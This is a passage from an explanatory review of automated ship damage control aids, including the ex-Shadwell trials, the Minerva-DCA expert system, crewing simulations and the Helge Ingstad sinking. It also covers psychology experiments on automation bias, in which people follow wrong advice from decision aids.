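The new detector found all five real fires, including one in smouldering bedding that the ordinary smoke detectors missed. But with a smouldering cable, an ordinary detector sounded after about 27 minutes and the new one after 37. The new detector was also no better at ignoring harmless smoke. Both kinds ignored toasting pastries and diesel exhaust but sounded for grinding and welding. During the grinding, the watch supervisor looked at the video, saw no fire and sent nobody. During the welding, network delays made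 the video arrive too late, and a team responded although there was no fire.

### A false fire on 27 September

In the last wartime test, the supervisory control system itself was wrong. The times below come from the timeline in the report's appendix and are in minutes and seconds after the simulated hit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:08 to 0:21 | The system identifies fires in four compartments from failed sensors and its damage forecast |
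| 0:27 | It readies the water mist in six neighbouring compartments |
| 0:56 | It declares a fully developed fire in one of those six, a combat systems maintenance room, from bad sensor data and the damage forecast |
| 1:06 | It switches the mist there to fire suppression |
| 2:44 | The damage control officer checks the video, sees no fire and corrects the system |
| 3:06 | The system clears the fire from its display |
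| 3:17 | The mist there returns to boundary cooling |

The room never got hotter than 50°C. The report's main text gives a brief electrical spike in a temperature sensor as the cause and does not mention the damage forecast, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The room was not on the list of places where the team deliberately corrupted the data, so the spike was probably a real fault.

The officer took 1 minute 48 seconds to catch the error, which was visible on camera because the camera did not depend on the temperature sensor. Later in the same test, the system raised a false fire alarm for an office whose sensors the team had corrupted. This time the officer sent investigators, who reported the room clear almost four minutes after the alarm. Checking by video is faster, but people can still inspect a room when smoke blocks the camera's view.

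The same test included a more dangerous error. The team had secretly disabled the mist in the chief petty officers' quarters before setting fire to the bedding there. The system detected the fire and sent the command to start the mist, but no water came out and the temperature rose to nearly 300°C. The crew had no indication that the mist had failed, because the valve sent no signal back and smoke hid the room from the camera. The report is inconsistent about when they realised. One passage says they still did not know several minutes later, while another says the officer had guessed by 8:27, when the crew received an order to set up a boundary with hoses outside the room. The obvious remedy is to measure the water flow, since a command to open a valve does not prove that it opened.

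### When the forecast helped

The system used the incoming missile's track to estimate, before impact, when it would hit and which compartments it would damage. Once the sensors in those compartments went dead, the system could combine the sensor failures with its estimate to outline most of the damage within 5 to 21 seconds. In 1998 trials without the system, this took an average of 18 minutes.

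Speed mattered most in the rooms next to the damage. In the second wartime test, the system had the water mist ready in a missile equipment room about half a minute after the hit. Three minutes later, heat from the fire next door ignited a bin of wood in the room, and the temperature reached about 230°C. The system started the mist within 38 seconds, which put the fire out before investigators arrived. In the last test, the mist cooled the same room enough that the bin never caught fire.

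These successes make a fair case for spraying before anyone has checked. Spraying after a false alarm wets a room, perhaps one with expensive electronics in it, whereas waiting can let a real fire destroy the room and spread. The case is much weaker for actions that are harder to reverse, such as sending a team through a door or flooding a compartment.

The system could also miss fires. In that second test, a fire in an office pushed the temperature above 100°C without triggering the mist, and the officer noticed it on video. Spotting it required watching the screens constantly, so the report recommends software that can recognise a fire in the pictures.

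Because the missile was simulated, the trials could not show how closely the forecast would match real blast damage. Williams and colleagues ask for tests with and without the forecast, and one participant wanted to know how accurate it was. The corrupted sensor data had a similar weakness. The report calls the method of corrupting it a best guess, because nobody had measured what an explosion does to a ship's sensor network.

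### When people update the picture

Crew reports corrected many of the system's mistakes but also added new ones. In the first wartime test, investigators found a hot door, and someone in the control room recorded a fire in the storeroom behind it, though there was none. The same thing happened with another hot compartment, and investigators also reported a nonexistent fire in an office. A hot door, a hot room and a fire call for different actions, so an electronic incident board should record what the investigator observed and who reported it.

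Radio contact was poor throughout, and some reports and orders never arrived. Participants suggested giving investigators handheld computers to enter their findings directly. This would save time, but a mistaken report would also reach everyone faster.

The display also caused problems. When the system isolated a break in the fire main, the notice appeared only briefly, so an officer looking elsewhere could miss it. The system then repeated the list of dead hose connections under every fire. With six dead connections and four fires, the officer had to pass on 24 items or clear them with 48 clicks. In the third wartime test, confusion over which connections worked delayed the crew in setting their boundaries. Setting them took more than eight minutes, compared with less than four in each of the other tests.

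### From 105 people to 45

Williams and colleagues conclude that, with this equipment and better procedures, a modern destroyer could reduce its damage control organisation from 105 people to 45. The wartime tests used 24 people, about half of the smaller organisation. They put out the fires in the damaged area in about 37 minutes, a little over the target of 33, and kept the damage from spreading out of control. The other half would deal with a second fire or flood elsewhere in the ship. No test used both halves together, so the claim that 45 people can handle two major incidents at once is an extrapolation.

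Much of the saving came from reorganisation. The 1998 trials, which used equipment already found on new ships, had concluded that 70 people with improved procedures could do as well as 105:

saved by better procedures: 105 − 70 = 35

saved by the new equipment and further reorganisation: 70 − 45 = 25

The scenarios were also easier for the crew in some respects because the designers assumed that the ship still had power and propulsion after the hit, that its computer network had repaired itself, and that everyone in the damage control organisation had survived. A real missile hit might leave fewer than 45 people to do the work and no power for the screens. According to the report, a ship would need more people unless its other mechanical and electrical systems could also isolate their own damage.

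The report calls this kind of supervisory control technology essential for future warships with small crews and says that the Navy could begin using the DC-ARM systems immediately. It also recommends work on the supervisory control system's reliability, because the system locked up in some of the tests, and participants said that the video and water mist had appeared to lock up as well. Electrical interference with temperature sensors caused three false fire alarms in the wartime tests, so the report recommends better shielding and filtering.

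The trials support some parts of the system more than others. The fire main valves worked in all three tests that needed them, although in one test a badly adjusted pressure sensor made the system close off more pipe than necessary. The mist was effective wherever water reached the nozzles. The picture of the damage was useful but contained errors in every wartime test. It also needed an officer with working cameras and people to send.

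### The Dutch design for a crew of 50

The Dutch navy designed its Holland-class patrol vessels, which are about the size of frigates, for a total crew of 50. The ships have automatic water mist in machinery spaces and cabins, and hose reels that one or two people can handle more easily than ordinary fire hoses. The engineering control room can stay empty in normal service because engineers carry handheld devices that show the state of the machinery.

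For damage control, the navy and the automation company Imtech replaced the paper plans with electronic incident boards. When someone drags a fire symbol into a compartment, it appears on every board in the ship. The boards also show readings from fire detectors and doors, and can display camera images. The designers began with the crew's tasks and tested prototypes with the people who would use the boards.

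The two organisations also worked on software to carry out stored procedures, including kill cards. In automatic mode, the software performs the steps itself. In its other modes, it waits for the operator to accept them, which is known as approval mode. Officers can write new procedures during the ship's life and test them ashore first, which is a sensible way to deal with lists going out of date. The software was still under development in 2015, after the ships had entered service.

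These vessels have a crew of 50 for the whole ship, which seems even more ambitious than 45 for damage control alone. However, the navy built them for operations with a low level of violence, so they don't carry a destroyer's weapons and aren't designed to survive the same attacks. The design shows that a navy was willing to rely on automation for routine work and early firefighting, but it is weaker evidence of how 50 people would cope with a missile hit.

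Geertsma describes plans for future ships with enough sensors and cameras in every room that, after a hit, the crew would search only the rooms whose sensors had suffered serious damage, instead of the whole ship. Teams could then start on the worst problems immediately. But some sensors might still work and give wrong readings, as several did on Shadwell, and the crew would have no reason to visit those rooms. A quick search of a few apparently undamaged rooms would help guard against this.

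### A digital twin that proposes plans

A more recent design would rely mainly on machine learning for its forecasts. *Digital Twin Framework for Predictive Simulation and Decision Support* (2025), from the Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan and the China Coast Guard Academy, proposes a digital twin that simulates flooding, fire and smoke together. This matters because a ship's lean changes where water and smoke go.

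Detailed simulations of fire and flooding are too slow to use in an emergency, so the framework trains a neural network to imitate them and produce a forecast in seconds. The software then ranks two or three plans and shows which measurements influenced them. By default a person approves the plan, and the operator can cancel it with one click.

The framework describes four levels of development:

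| Level | What the twin does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models the ship and a single hazard in fixed conditions | Error of 15% or less |
| 2 | Simulates several hazards from live data | Error of 12% or less |
| 3 | Proposes and ranks two or three plans | Plans ready within 5 seconds |
| 4 | Sends commands to pumps, valves and ventilation, and corrects itself from the results | Decision accuracy of 90% or more |

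At the fourth level, the system needs a person's confirmation only for safety-critical actions, but the operator can still override it at any time.

Most of these numbers are goals, but the paper reports a measured time of 1.8 seconds or less for the simulation step, within its 2-second budget. It describes the planned 10% cut in prediction error at each recalibration as an unmeasured engineering target. It validates the forecasting model by its speed and by its error against detailed fluid simulations, and provides for tests that connect real control equipment to a simulated ship. Agreement with a detailed simulation shows that the network imitates that simulation well, but not that either matches what happens on a burning ship. The paper lists scarce data from real ships among the field's main problems.

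Two of the measures are also easier to satisfy than they look. The first is the real-time factor:

real-time factor = simulated time ÷ computing time

The target is any factor above 1. At a factor of 1.1, a five-minute forecast would take about four and a half minutes to compute and would be nearly useless by then. Delivering it within the framework's own 3-second limit would require a factor of 100.

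The second is decision accuracy, which the paper defines as whether the result matches the system's own target. If the target is to halve the rate of flooding, a cut of between 45% and 55% counts as accurate. A cut of 70% would apparently count as a miss, although any crew would prefer it. A system could also score 100% even if it chose the wrong flood to deal with. A better test would compare the system's plans with those of experienced officers in the same emergency, and measure how much of the ship each saved.

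### Stability calculators and the loss of Helge Ingstad

Flooding can sink a ship by weighing it down, but it can also capsize one that still has plenty of buoyancy. A stability calculator estimates how close the ship is to either. The most important number at small angles is the metacentric height, or GM, which gets smaller as weight moves higher in the ship. It determines the lever that turns a leaning ship upright again:

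righting lever = GM × sin(angle of heel)

Loose water reduces GM because it runs to the low side and pulls the ship further over. For seawater in a rectangular compartment,

loss of GM = length × width³ ÷ (12 × volume the ship displaces)

Take an invented frigate that displaces 4,800 cubic metres and has a GM of 1 metre. Firefighters leave half a metre of water in a compartment 10 metres long and 12 metres wide:

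10 × 12³ ÷ (12 × 4,800) = 0.3 metres

The water weighs just over 1% as much as the ship, but its movement reduces the GM by 30%. Because the loss is proportional to the cube of the compartment's width, a watertight wall down the middle would cut it to a quarter of that. An officer is unlikely to calculate this by hand for several compartments during a fire.

The calculator needs the tank levels, the depth of water in each flooded compartment and which compartments are open to each other. The version that Imtech and the Dutch navy were developing takes leak data from the electronic incident board and shows the current stability, the trend and the worst case, each in green, orange or red. The colours are quick to read, but their accuracy depends on the reported water levels, which may be guesses in the early minutes.

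The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad had no working stability calculator when it collided with the tanker Sola TS near Bergen early on 8 November 2018. The collision tore open the frigate's starboard side and flooded three watertight compartments. The crew consulted the ship's stability documents and concluded that the frigate had poor stability but could stay afloat, and that they would have to consider it lost if more compartments flooded. They then found water entering the gear room through the hollow propeller shafts, and prepared to evacuate.

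All 137 people aboard survived, but they left doors and hatches open behind them. Water continued to spread through the ship, which later sank. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that closing the doors and hatches could have prevented the sinking.

A working calculator might have helped the crew compare the ship's chances with its doors open and closed. But a calculation based on watertight compartments may assume that every door is closed, which would have made the answer dangerously optimistic. Door sensors like those on Shadwell could have shown which doors were open. One participant in the Shadwell trials called keeping track of doors and hatches a "huge headache" on any ship, and asked for software that would list which ones were still open. A crew preparing to abandon ship could use such a list, which requires no forecast, to decide which doors to close on the way out.

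## What trials show when crews use damage control aids

Most of the evidence that damage control aids work comes from simulators. An expert system handled simulated fires and floods better than Navy officers did. In a Canadian model, a highly automated ship could deal with fires faster with less than half the crew, and novices in virtual reality scored higher with spoken guidance. None of these studies required a trained crew to decide whether to believe an aid that might be wrong.

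### An expert system that competed with Navy officers

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois built Minerva-DCA, an expert system that can take the damage control officer's place in a simulated emergency. It was part of DC-Train, a simulator for training officers at a US Navy school. Bulitko and Wilkins (1999) reported in *Automated Instructor Assistant for Ship Damage Control* that Minerva-DCA saved 89 more ships than Navy officers did in about 500 simulated crises, which they called a 76% improvement.

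Minerva has a blackboard design, in which separate parts of the program share a record of the problem, called the blackboard. The program uses its stored knowledge to post possible actions there, such as fighting a fire or investigating an alarm. It then scores the actions, carries out the best one, updates the blackboard and starts again.

A companion paper, *Using Petri Nets to Represent Context in Blackboard Scheduling* (1999), explains how a version called Minerva-5 does the scoring. It forecasts the state of the ship with a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the events that follow from them. In a simple example from the paper, fire spreads to the neighbouring compartments 5 to 7 minutes after it engulfs a room, unless someone is fighting it. If the fire engulfed the room between 3:12 and 3:44 on the scenario clock, the forecast for the neighbours is

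earliest: 3:12 + 5:00 = 8:12

latest: 3:44 + 7:00 = 10:44

Minerva-5 predicts the ship's state up to ten minutes ahead, with and without each action, and rates each predicted state by the time left before a major disaster. It also gives credit for the importance of the action's goal, so sending someone to investigate a possible fire can score well even though that doesn't put the fire out. The researchers wrote the Petri net by hand, but a machine learning program derived the ratings from scenarios that an earlier version, Minerva-4, had played.

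### What counted as a saved ship

The officers and the two versions of Minerva each handled 160 scenarios aboard a simulated destroyer, 480 in all. A ship was "lost" if it suffered a major disaster, such as an explosion in a missile compartment. Otherwise, it was "saved" if no fire, flood or other crisis was still active after 25 minutes, and "possibly saved" if one was.

| Who handled the crisis | Lost | Possibly saved | Saved |
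|---|---|---|---|
| Navy officers | 39 | 93 | 28 |
| Minerva-4 | 28 | 22 | 110 |
| Minerva-5 | 21 | 22 | 117 |

The headline figures match Minerva-5's results:

117 − 28 = 89 ships

89 ÷ 117 = 76%

The 76% therefore appears to be the difference in ships saved as a share of Minerva's total. Minerva saved more than four times as many ships as the officers did, but losses fell by only 46%, from 39 ships to 21.

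Most of the difference comes from the 93 ships that the officers had not lost but had not yet made safe. If every "possibly saved" ship had eventually been saved, the officers would have saved 121 ships and Minerva-5 139, a difference of 18. The result is strong evidence that Minerva-5 worked faster, but weaker evidence that it made better decisions.

Some of that speed may have come from Minerva passing its orders straight to the simulator. Officers using the original version of DC-Train gave theirs through menus, according to *Intelligent Systems for Training Damage Control Assistants* (Peters, Bratt and colleagues, 2004). Minerva also had an advantage because its ratings came from scenarios in the same simulator used to test it.

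The officers in this comparison competed against Minerva instead of using its advice, so the results can't show how well an officer and the program would do together. An officer who supervised Minerva might catch its mistakes and save some of the 21 ships it lost, but might also reject good orders or take so long to check them that a fire spread. For human oversight, the balance between these effects matters more than which side won.

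The program could explain its reasoning and criticise a user's decisions, and the Navy school used a scoring package based on it. Peters and colleagues at Stanford University later built a spoken tutor for the same simulator. Thirty participants new to damage control each completed four main sessions and received tutoring on a different topic after each of the first three. The researchers found that tutoring improved performance more than practice on the simulator alone.

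This is good evidence that software can teach damage control. However, the tutor reviewed each emergency after it had ended, so nobody had to act on its advice during a fire. Students' scores also depended partly on how many of the expert program's actions they took. That is reasonable when the program is right, but a student who noticed a mistake and did something better could lose marks.

### Simulated crews of 160, 120 and 70

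A Canadian study asked whether automation could make up for a smaller crew. It used a computer model from 2008 in which simulated people and machines carried out damage control tasks while a separate program calculated how fire and smoke spread. Chow (2012), in *Analysis of a simulation experiment on optimized crewing for damage control*, compared three designs:

- The baseline had 160 people available for damage control and traditional equipment. Someone had to enter a compartment to find out where it was flooding.
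- Medium automation had 120 people and flood detectors below the waterline. It could also shut down ventilation and close isolation valves if the operator approved.
- Full automation had 70 people and flood detectors in every compartment. It added sensors for damage to the hull and a water mist system to contain fires.

Every run included two fires and a hole in the hull. In the medium scenario, the hole was 10 centimetres across and 1 metre below the waterline. In the harder scenario, it was 15 centimetres across and 2 metres down, the fires were ten times as intense, and 20 crew members were out of action. The model ran each combination 25 times. The table gives the averages for the medium scenario.

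| Automation and crew | Reliability | Fire response (seconds) | Compartments affected by fire | Flood response (seconds) | Highest floodwater (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 70 people | 100% | 774 | 4.1 | 1,843 | 2.36 |
| Full, 70 people | 75% | 1,282 | 20.7 | 1,522 | 1.94 |
| Medium, 120 people | 100% | 1,817 | 48.8 | 1,977 | 2.53 |
| Medium, 120 people | 75% | 2,033 | 49.3 | 2,090 | 2.68 |
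| Baseline, 160 people | 100% | 1,996 | 48.2 | 1,704 | 2.18 |

Full automation was clearly best against fire. Even at 75% reliability, it was faster on average than medium automation that never failed. But the drop in reliability added 508 seconds, about eight and a half minutes.

Damage grew more sharply than the delay as the automation became less reliable. A compartment counted as affected if it became too smoky, too hot for standard military computers, or too full of carbon monoxide. With perfect automation, the fires affected no compartments in 21 of the 25 runs. At 75% reliability, that happened only once. In the harder scenario, the average number of affected compartments rose from 13.6 to 40.9, out of 77 in the model.

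Medium automation was disappointing. Its fire response was about three minutes faster than the baseline's, but roughly as many compartments were affected. It was also the slowest of the three designs at dealing with floods. One possible reason is that it removed 40 people but gave the remaining crew little new equipment for flooding beyond the detectors. Chow suggests that a different version of medium automation might do much better.

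### Doubts about the flood results

Full automation dealt with the flood more than five minutes faster at 75% reliability than at 100%. Chow calls this counterintuitive and recommends checking for a software bug before anyone uses the model further.

The water levels give another reason for doubt. In both scenarios, the highest level works out at about 1.3 millimetres for every second of response time. But the flow through a hole depends on its area and on the square root of its depth, so the harder scenario should have let in water about three times as fast at first:

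(15 ÷ 10)² × √(2 ÷ 1) = 3.2

The model may not have taken the size and depth of the hole into account. Until someone explains this, the flood results are a poor basis for choosing between designs.

### What the simulated crews could not do

The study changed crew size and automation together, so it can't separate their effects. For fires, the smallest crew did best, which suggests that the equipment more than made up for having fewer people. But nobody tested 160 people with full automation or 120 with baseline equipment. A navy that wants to know how many people it can safely remove needs to test several crew sizes with the same equipment.

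The simulated people also could not trust the automation too much or too little. Some of the automation worked in approval mode, but no simulated operator could approve bad advice out of habit or switch off a useful system after a false alarm. The 508-second figure therefore excludes the harm from misplaced trust, which could be larger. Chow cites a review that found people monitored less well with automation below about 70% reliability than with none, and recommends testing reliability levels from 100% down to 50%.

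Chow also calls for experiments with real people, for example to measure how long a crew takes to do a job by hand after the automation fails. Two experienced naval engineers had checked the model's task times, but expert estimates can leave out the minutes a crew spends working out that the automation has failed.

A US Navy simulator addresses part of this problem. In *Quantitative Assessment of Manned Damage Control Performance*, Hoover, Farley and colleagues (2009) criticise older models for leaving out communication failures and bad decisions, an omission that practically guarantees the crew "wins". Their prototype models each crew member individually, with a skill level, and messages between crew members can be lost. But it leaves out supervisory control systems, the kind of software the Navy tried aboard ex-Shadwell, and the researchers say the effect of these systems still needs to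 be measured.

### Novices with spoken guidance

In an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Yu, Rowan and colleagues gave people advice during simulated emergencies (*Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR*, 2025). They recruited 33 students and civilian employees with little damage control experience beyond initial training. Each wore a virtual reality headset and led a fire team through four five-minute scenarios in a ship's engine room or crew's mess.

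The participants had to identify the type of fire, direct the firefighting, cut off electrical power and remove flammable materials. They also had to watch for fires that reignited, report injured people and track four team members' air supplies. In one scenario they had no help. In the others they received text on the display, spoken instructions or both, with the order varied between participants. Participants were scored on the tasks they completed, with penalties for errors.

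| Guidance | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.75 |
| Visual | 80.74 |
| Visual and spoken | 82.31 |
| Spoken | 86.64 |

Participants did better with spoken, visual or combined guidance than with none, and they did best with spoken guidance. These differences were too large to put down to chance, but the small difference between visual and combined guidance was not. Spoken guidance probably competed less for attention because firefighting is already visually demanding. Some participants called the visual guidance distracting, and at least one did not remember seeing it.

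Yu and colleagues expected the guidance to reduce mental workload, but neither the participants' own workload ratings nor their heart and skin measurements changed significantly. The researchers conclude that novices did not notice how much harder the task was without help. That is possible, but the participants rated the unaided scenario as the most difficult in a separate question. The guidance may also have helped them do more without making them less busy.

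The measurements also may not have been able to detect a change. According to the paper's abstract, realistic virtual reality can make such measures less sensitive, but according to its results section, poor sensitivity was not the explanation. Average simulator sickness scores also rose from about 6 in the first run to 72 in the fourth. Because the order varied, this increase should not have favoured any one kind of guidance, but it could have hidden small changes in workload.

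Yu and colleagues recommend that the Navy consider spoken guidance for novices. They acknowledge that virtual reality leaves out the heat and heavy equipment of a real fire, and that people working as a team might respond differently.

### Good advice makes obedience look like skill

Yu and colleagues describe no condition in which the guidance was wrong, so a participant who obeyed every instruction without thinking could have done very well. The experiment shows that good advice helps novices, but not whether they would notice bad advice. The form of guidance that worked best might also be the most likely to lead people into mistakes, since a voice is hard to ignore.

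A rough calculation shows why this matters. Spoken guidance raised the average score by 12.9 points. Suppose that participants always obey it, and that wrong guidance would lower their score by 40 points, an invented figure. The guidance would stop being worthwhile, on average, if it were wrong in this share of scenarios:

12.9 ÷ (12.9 + 40) = 24%

That leaves a fairly comfortable margin, but the share would fall to about 3% if wrong guidance lowered the score by 400 points. An average score is also a poor way to judge advice that could send a team into a burning room.

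No published trial appears to have given trained crews a damage control aid with planted errors and compared them with crews working without it. The ex-Shadwell trials came closest, because fleet personnel had to deal with the system's real mistakes. But there were only four wartime tests, and no similar crews faced the same damage without the system, so the trials can't show how often crews follow bad advice.

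The Navy considered ways to measure how well a damage control system conveys the situation to the officer supervising it. In *Supervisory Control System for Ship Damage Control*, Wadlington, Sniezek and colleagues developed methods for doing this, including one based on video recordings. Because the display may be wrong, a test of oversight also needs to compare the officer's beliefs with the actual state of the ship.

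### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would test qualified damage control officers and their control room teams in a simulator. Some teams would use an aid that is usually right, similar teams would face the same emergencies without it, and the aid would also handle each emergency alone. If the aided teams did better than the unaided ones but worse than the aid alone, the advice would be useful but the human check would do more harm than good, at least in those emergencies.

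The researchers would plant a few errors that the team could discover from independent evidence:

| Planted error | How the team could find it | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| The aid reports a fire in an undamaged room | Look at the camera or send an investigator | Sending a hose team or flooding the room (commission error) |
| The aid recommends cooling the wrong bulkhead | Compare the deck plan with investigators' reports | Following the recommendation (commission error) |
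| The aid misses a fire next to the damaged area | Watch the cameras and check neighbouring rooms | Leaving the fire to spread (omission error) |
| The aid shows the water mist running when no water is coming out | Check the water flow and the room temperature | Failing to send people with hoses (omission error) |

Researchers should also record how long each check takes and how often teams reject correct advice. A team that refused every recommendation would catch every wrong one but gain nothing from the aid.

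The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose unaided teams make a particular mistake 10% of the time, and teams with wrong advice make it 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² = 59

Twenty aided teams facing three planted errors each would make 60 decisions, and 20 unaided teams would face the same situations. The researchers would need somewhat more teams than this, because one team's three decisions are not fully independent.

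The errors must also be rare. If half the advice were wrong, the teams would soon check everything and look far more careful than crews who had used a good system for months. If 5% were wrong, each team would need 60 recommendations to encounter three errors. At ten recommendations per 25-minute scenario, that would take six scenarios, which would fit into two days. Most of the planted errors should come late, after the teams have had time to get used to good advice.

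Hoover and colleagues wrote in 2009 that there was no accepted, objective way to compare the performance of damage control teams. Counting compartments lost, people injured and essential systems still working would be a better measure than agreement with an expert program, which might be wrong. Letting each scenario run until the crisis ends would avoid the uncertainty about the 93 "possibly saved" ships.

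A larger version could give the same aid to full and reduced crews to separate the two effects that the Canadian study combined. It could also remove the cameras in some scenarios to test how much the crew's success depends on independent evidence. A few repeats aboard a training ship, with real smoke and heavy equipment, would show whether checks that take 30 seconds in a simulator take several minutes at sea.

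## How people come to follow wrong advice and miss unannounced faults

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments in which an automated aid makes planted errors. Damage control still has no experiments of this kind. The experiments below tested mostly students and some airline pilots, but no ships' crews. Nearly all of the aids were simple programs with scripted mistakes, not AI.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

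In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study comparing cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of this kind. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

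The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The numbers of correct responses below are calculated from the average results in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted them was on the same screen.

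The aid, which failed on 12% of events, still improved the overall score from about 84 to 89. If every event counted equally and people's behavior stayed the same, it would have stopped helping at a failure rate of about 20%. Events on a ship don't count equally, though, since one missed flood can outweigh a hundred prompt responses.

The students underestimated the aid but followed it anyway. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when both figures were actually 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

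Airline pilots made the same mistake in a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. When a false message announced an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Aviation Today reports that the same pilots later wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Accident investigators should therefore be careful with interviews, because an engineer may sincerely recall a gauge reading that never appeared.

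### Why agreement does not prove bias

An engineer who accepts wrong advice might have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it. Researchers can account for this by also giving the problem to people who don't have the aid, as Skitka's team did with the unannounced events.

Another way is to record each person's judgement before and after the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, which counts only correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns. Suppose 100 engineers see advice to replace a fuel pump when the real fault is a blocked filter, and 40 of them order the pump. If 15 had blamed the pump before seeing the advice and the other 85 had blamed the filter, the advice changed 25 correct judgements:

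25 ÷ 85 = 29%

The 40% agreement rate overstates the effect of the advice. The same records can show the opposite fault, in which an engineer keeps a wrong initial diagnosis despite good advice. But asking for a first judgement makes people think before they see the advice, so this method may underestimate bias in ordinary use.

It can also be hard to tell from someone's agreement with advice how they used it. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports an air traffic control experiment in which people made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. The study used a computational model to distinguish between weighing the aid's advice as one source of evidence among several and letting it trigger the response more or less directly.

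### The simulated life-support plant

The closest laboratory equivalent of an engine control room is a simulated life-support plant for a spacecraft. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used it to test 56 engineering students in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The plant controls its own oxygen, pressure and temperature until a valve sticks or a sensor fails. An alarm then lights up and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to order the right repair while recording carbon dioxide levels every minute, and may have to run part of the plant by hand until the repair is finished.

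The operator checks the diagnosis by clicking on a tank level, flow or graph, which then appears for ten seconds. The computer can therefore log which evidence each person opened and how long they spent on it.

One group of 14 students had no aid. Three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. The first aid gave a diagnosis, the second gave a diagnosis and recommended actions, and the third gave a diagnosis and carried out actions once the operator approved them. All the students had learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers had told those with aids to check every diagnosis.

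After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. This is strong evidence that the aid caused most of the errors.

### When attention is elsewhere

An engineer who relies on an alarm to monitor the cooling water may give full attention to a fuel transfer. Researchers call it complacency if the engineer then checks the cooling water too rarely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not overcome it.

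Researchers can measure complacency by counting how often people check readings when there is no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey did this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with 24 students and a similar life-support plant. During training, half the students experienced two faults that the diagnostic aid did not announce, while the others were only told that such faults could happen. Later, when there was no alarm, the first group checked about 19 readings a minute and the second about 14. When the aid then failed to announce a fault, 18% of the first group missed it, compared with 80% of the second.

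People can also open the right reading without taking it in. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on normal ones, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

The researchers investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly recall the readings, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. A log showing that an engineer opened the right page is therefore weak evidence that the engineer really checked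 the readings.

### Deference to a usually reliable source

Sometimes a person notices the contradiction and follows the advice anyway. Only one of the 11 students clearly did this, and he could not give a clear reason. Deference may be more common at sea, where the advice comes from a system the company has bought and the manufacturer supports. Skitka's team suggested that people tend to treat computers as authorities and assume that computers are smarter than their users.

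An aid's good record may strengthen this tendency. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

In the second life-support experiment, students did not follow wrong advice more often after a longer run of correct advice. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to show that a longer run makes people more careful. The students also used the aid for only a few hours, whereas an engineer might receive good advice for months before the first serious error.

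### When checking seems too expensive

People also skip checks because the time spent seems to bring no benefit. On average, a check that would reveal any error is worth making if

chance that the advice is wrong × loss from following it > cost of the check

Suppose that one recommendation in 200 is wrong, that following it wastes 10 hours, and that each check takes 4 minutes. The average saving from a check is

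600 minutes ÷ 200 = 3 minutes

If only hours of work count, the engineer is right to skip the 4-minute check. The check is easily worth the time if wrong advice could black out the ship in a narrow channel. But the engineer spends the 4 minutes every time and may go a whole career without seeing that blackout.

Researchers can measure this effect by making checks harder. In the first life-support experiment, students completed about 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to adjust the plant and watch what happened. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip those adjustments.

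The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar effect in an experiment where 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

People may spend more time checking an aid's advice if approving it quickly saves no time. In an earlier life-support experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid acted unless the participant vetoed it, but always waited a fixed time first. Participants using this aid, who gained no time by approving quickly, spent more time checking than those with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make this result hard to interpret.

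### More automation and worse recovery

A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, most with student participants, that compared different amounts of automation. More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34).

The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also selected actions, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90. These figures come from at most six experiments, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

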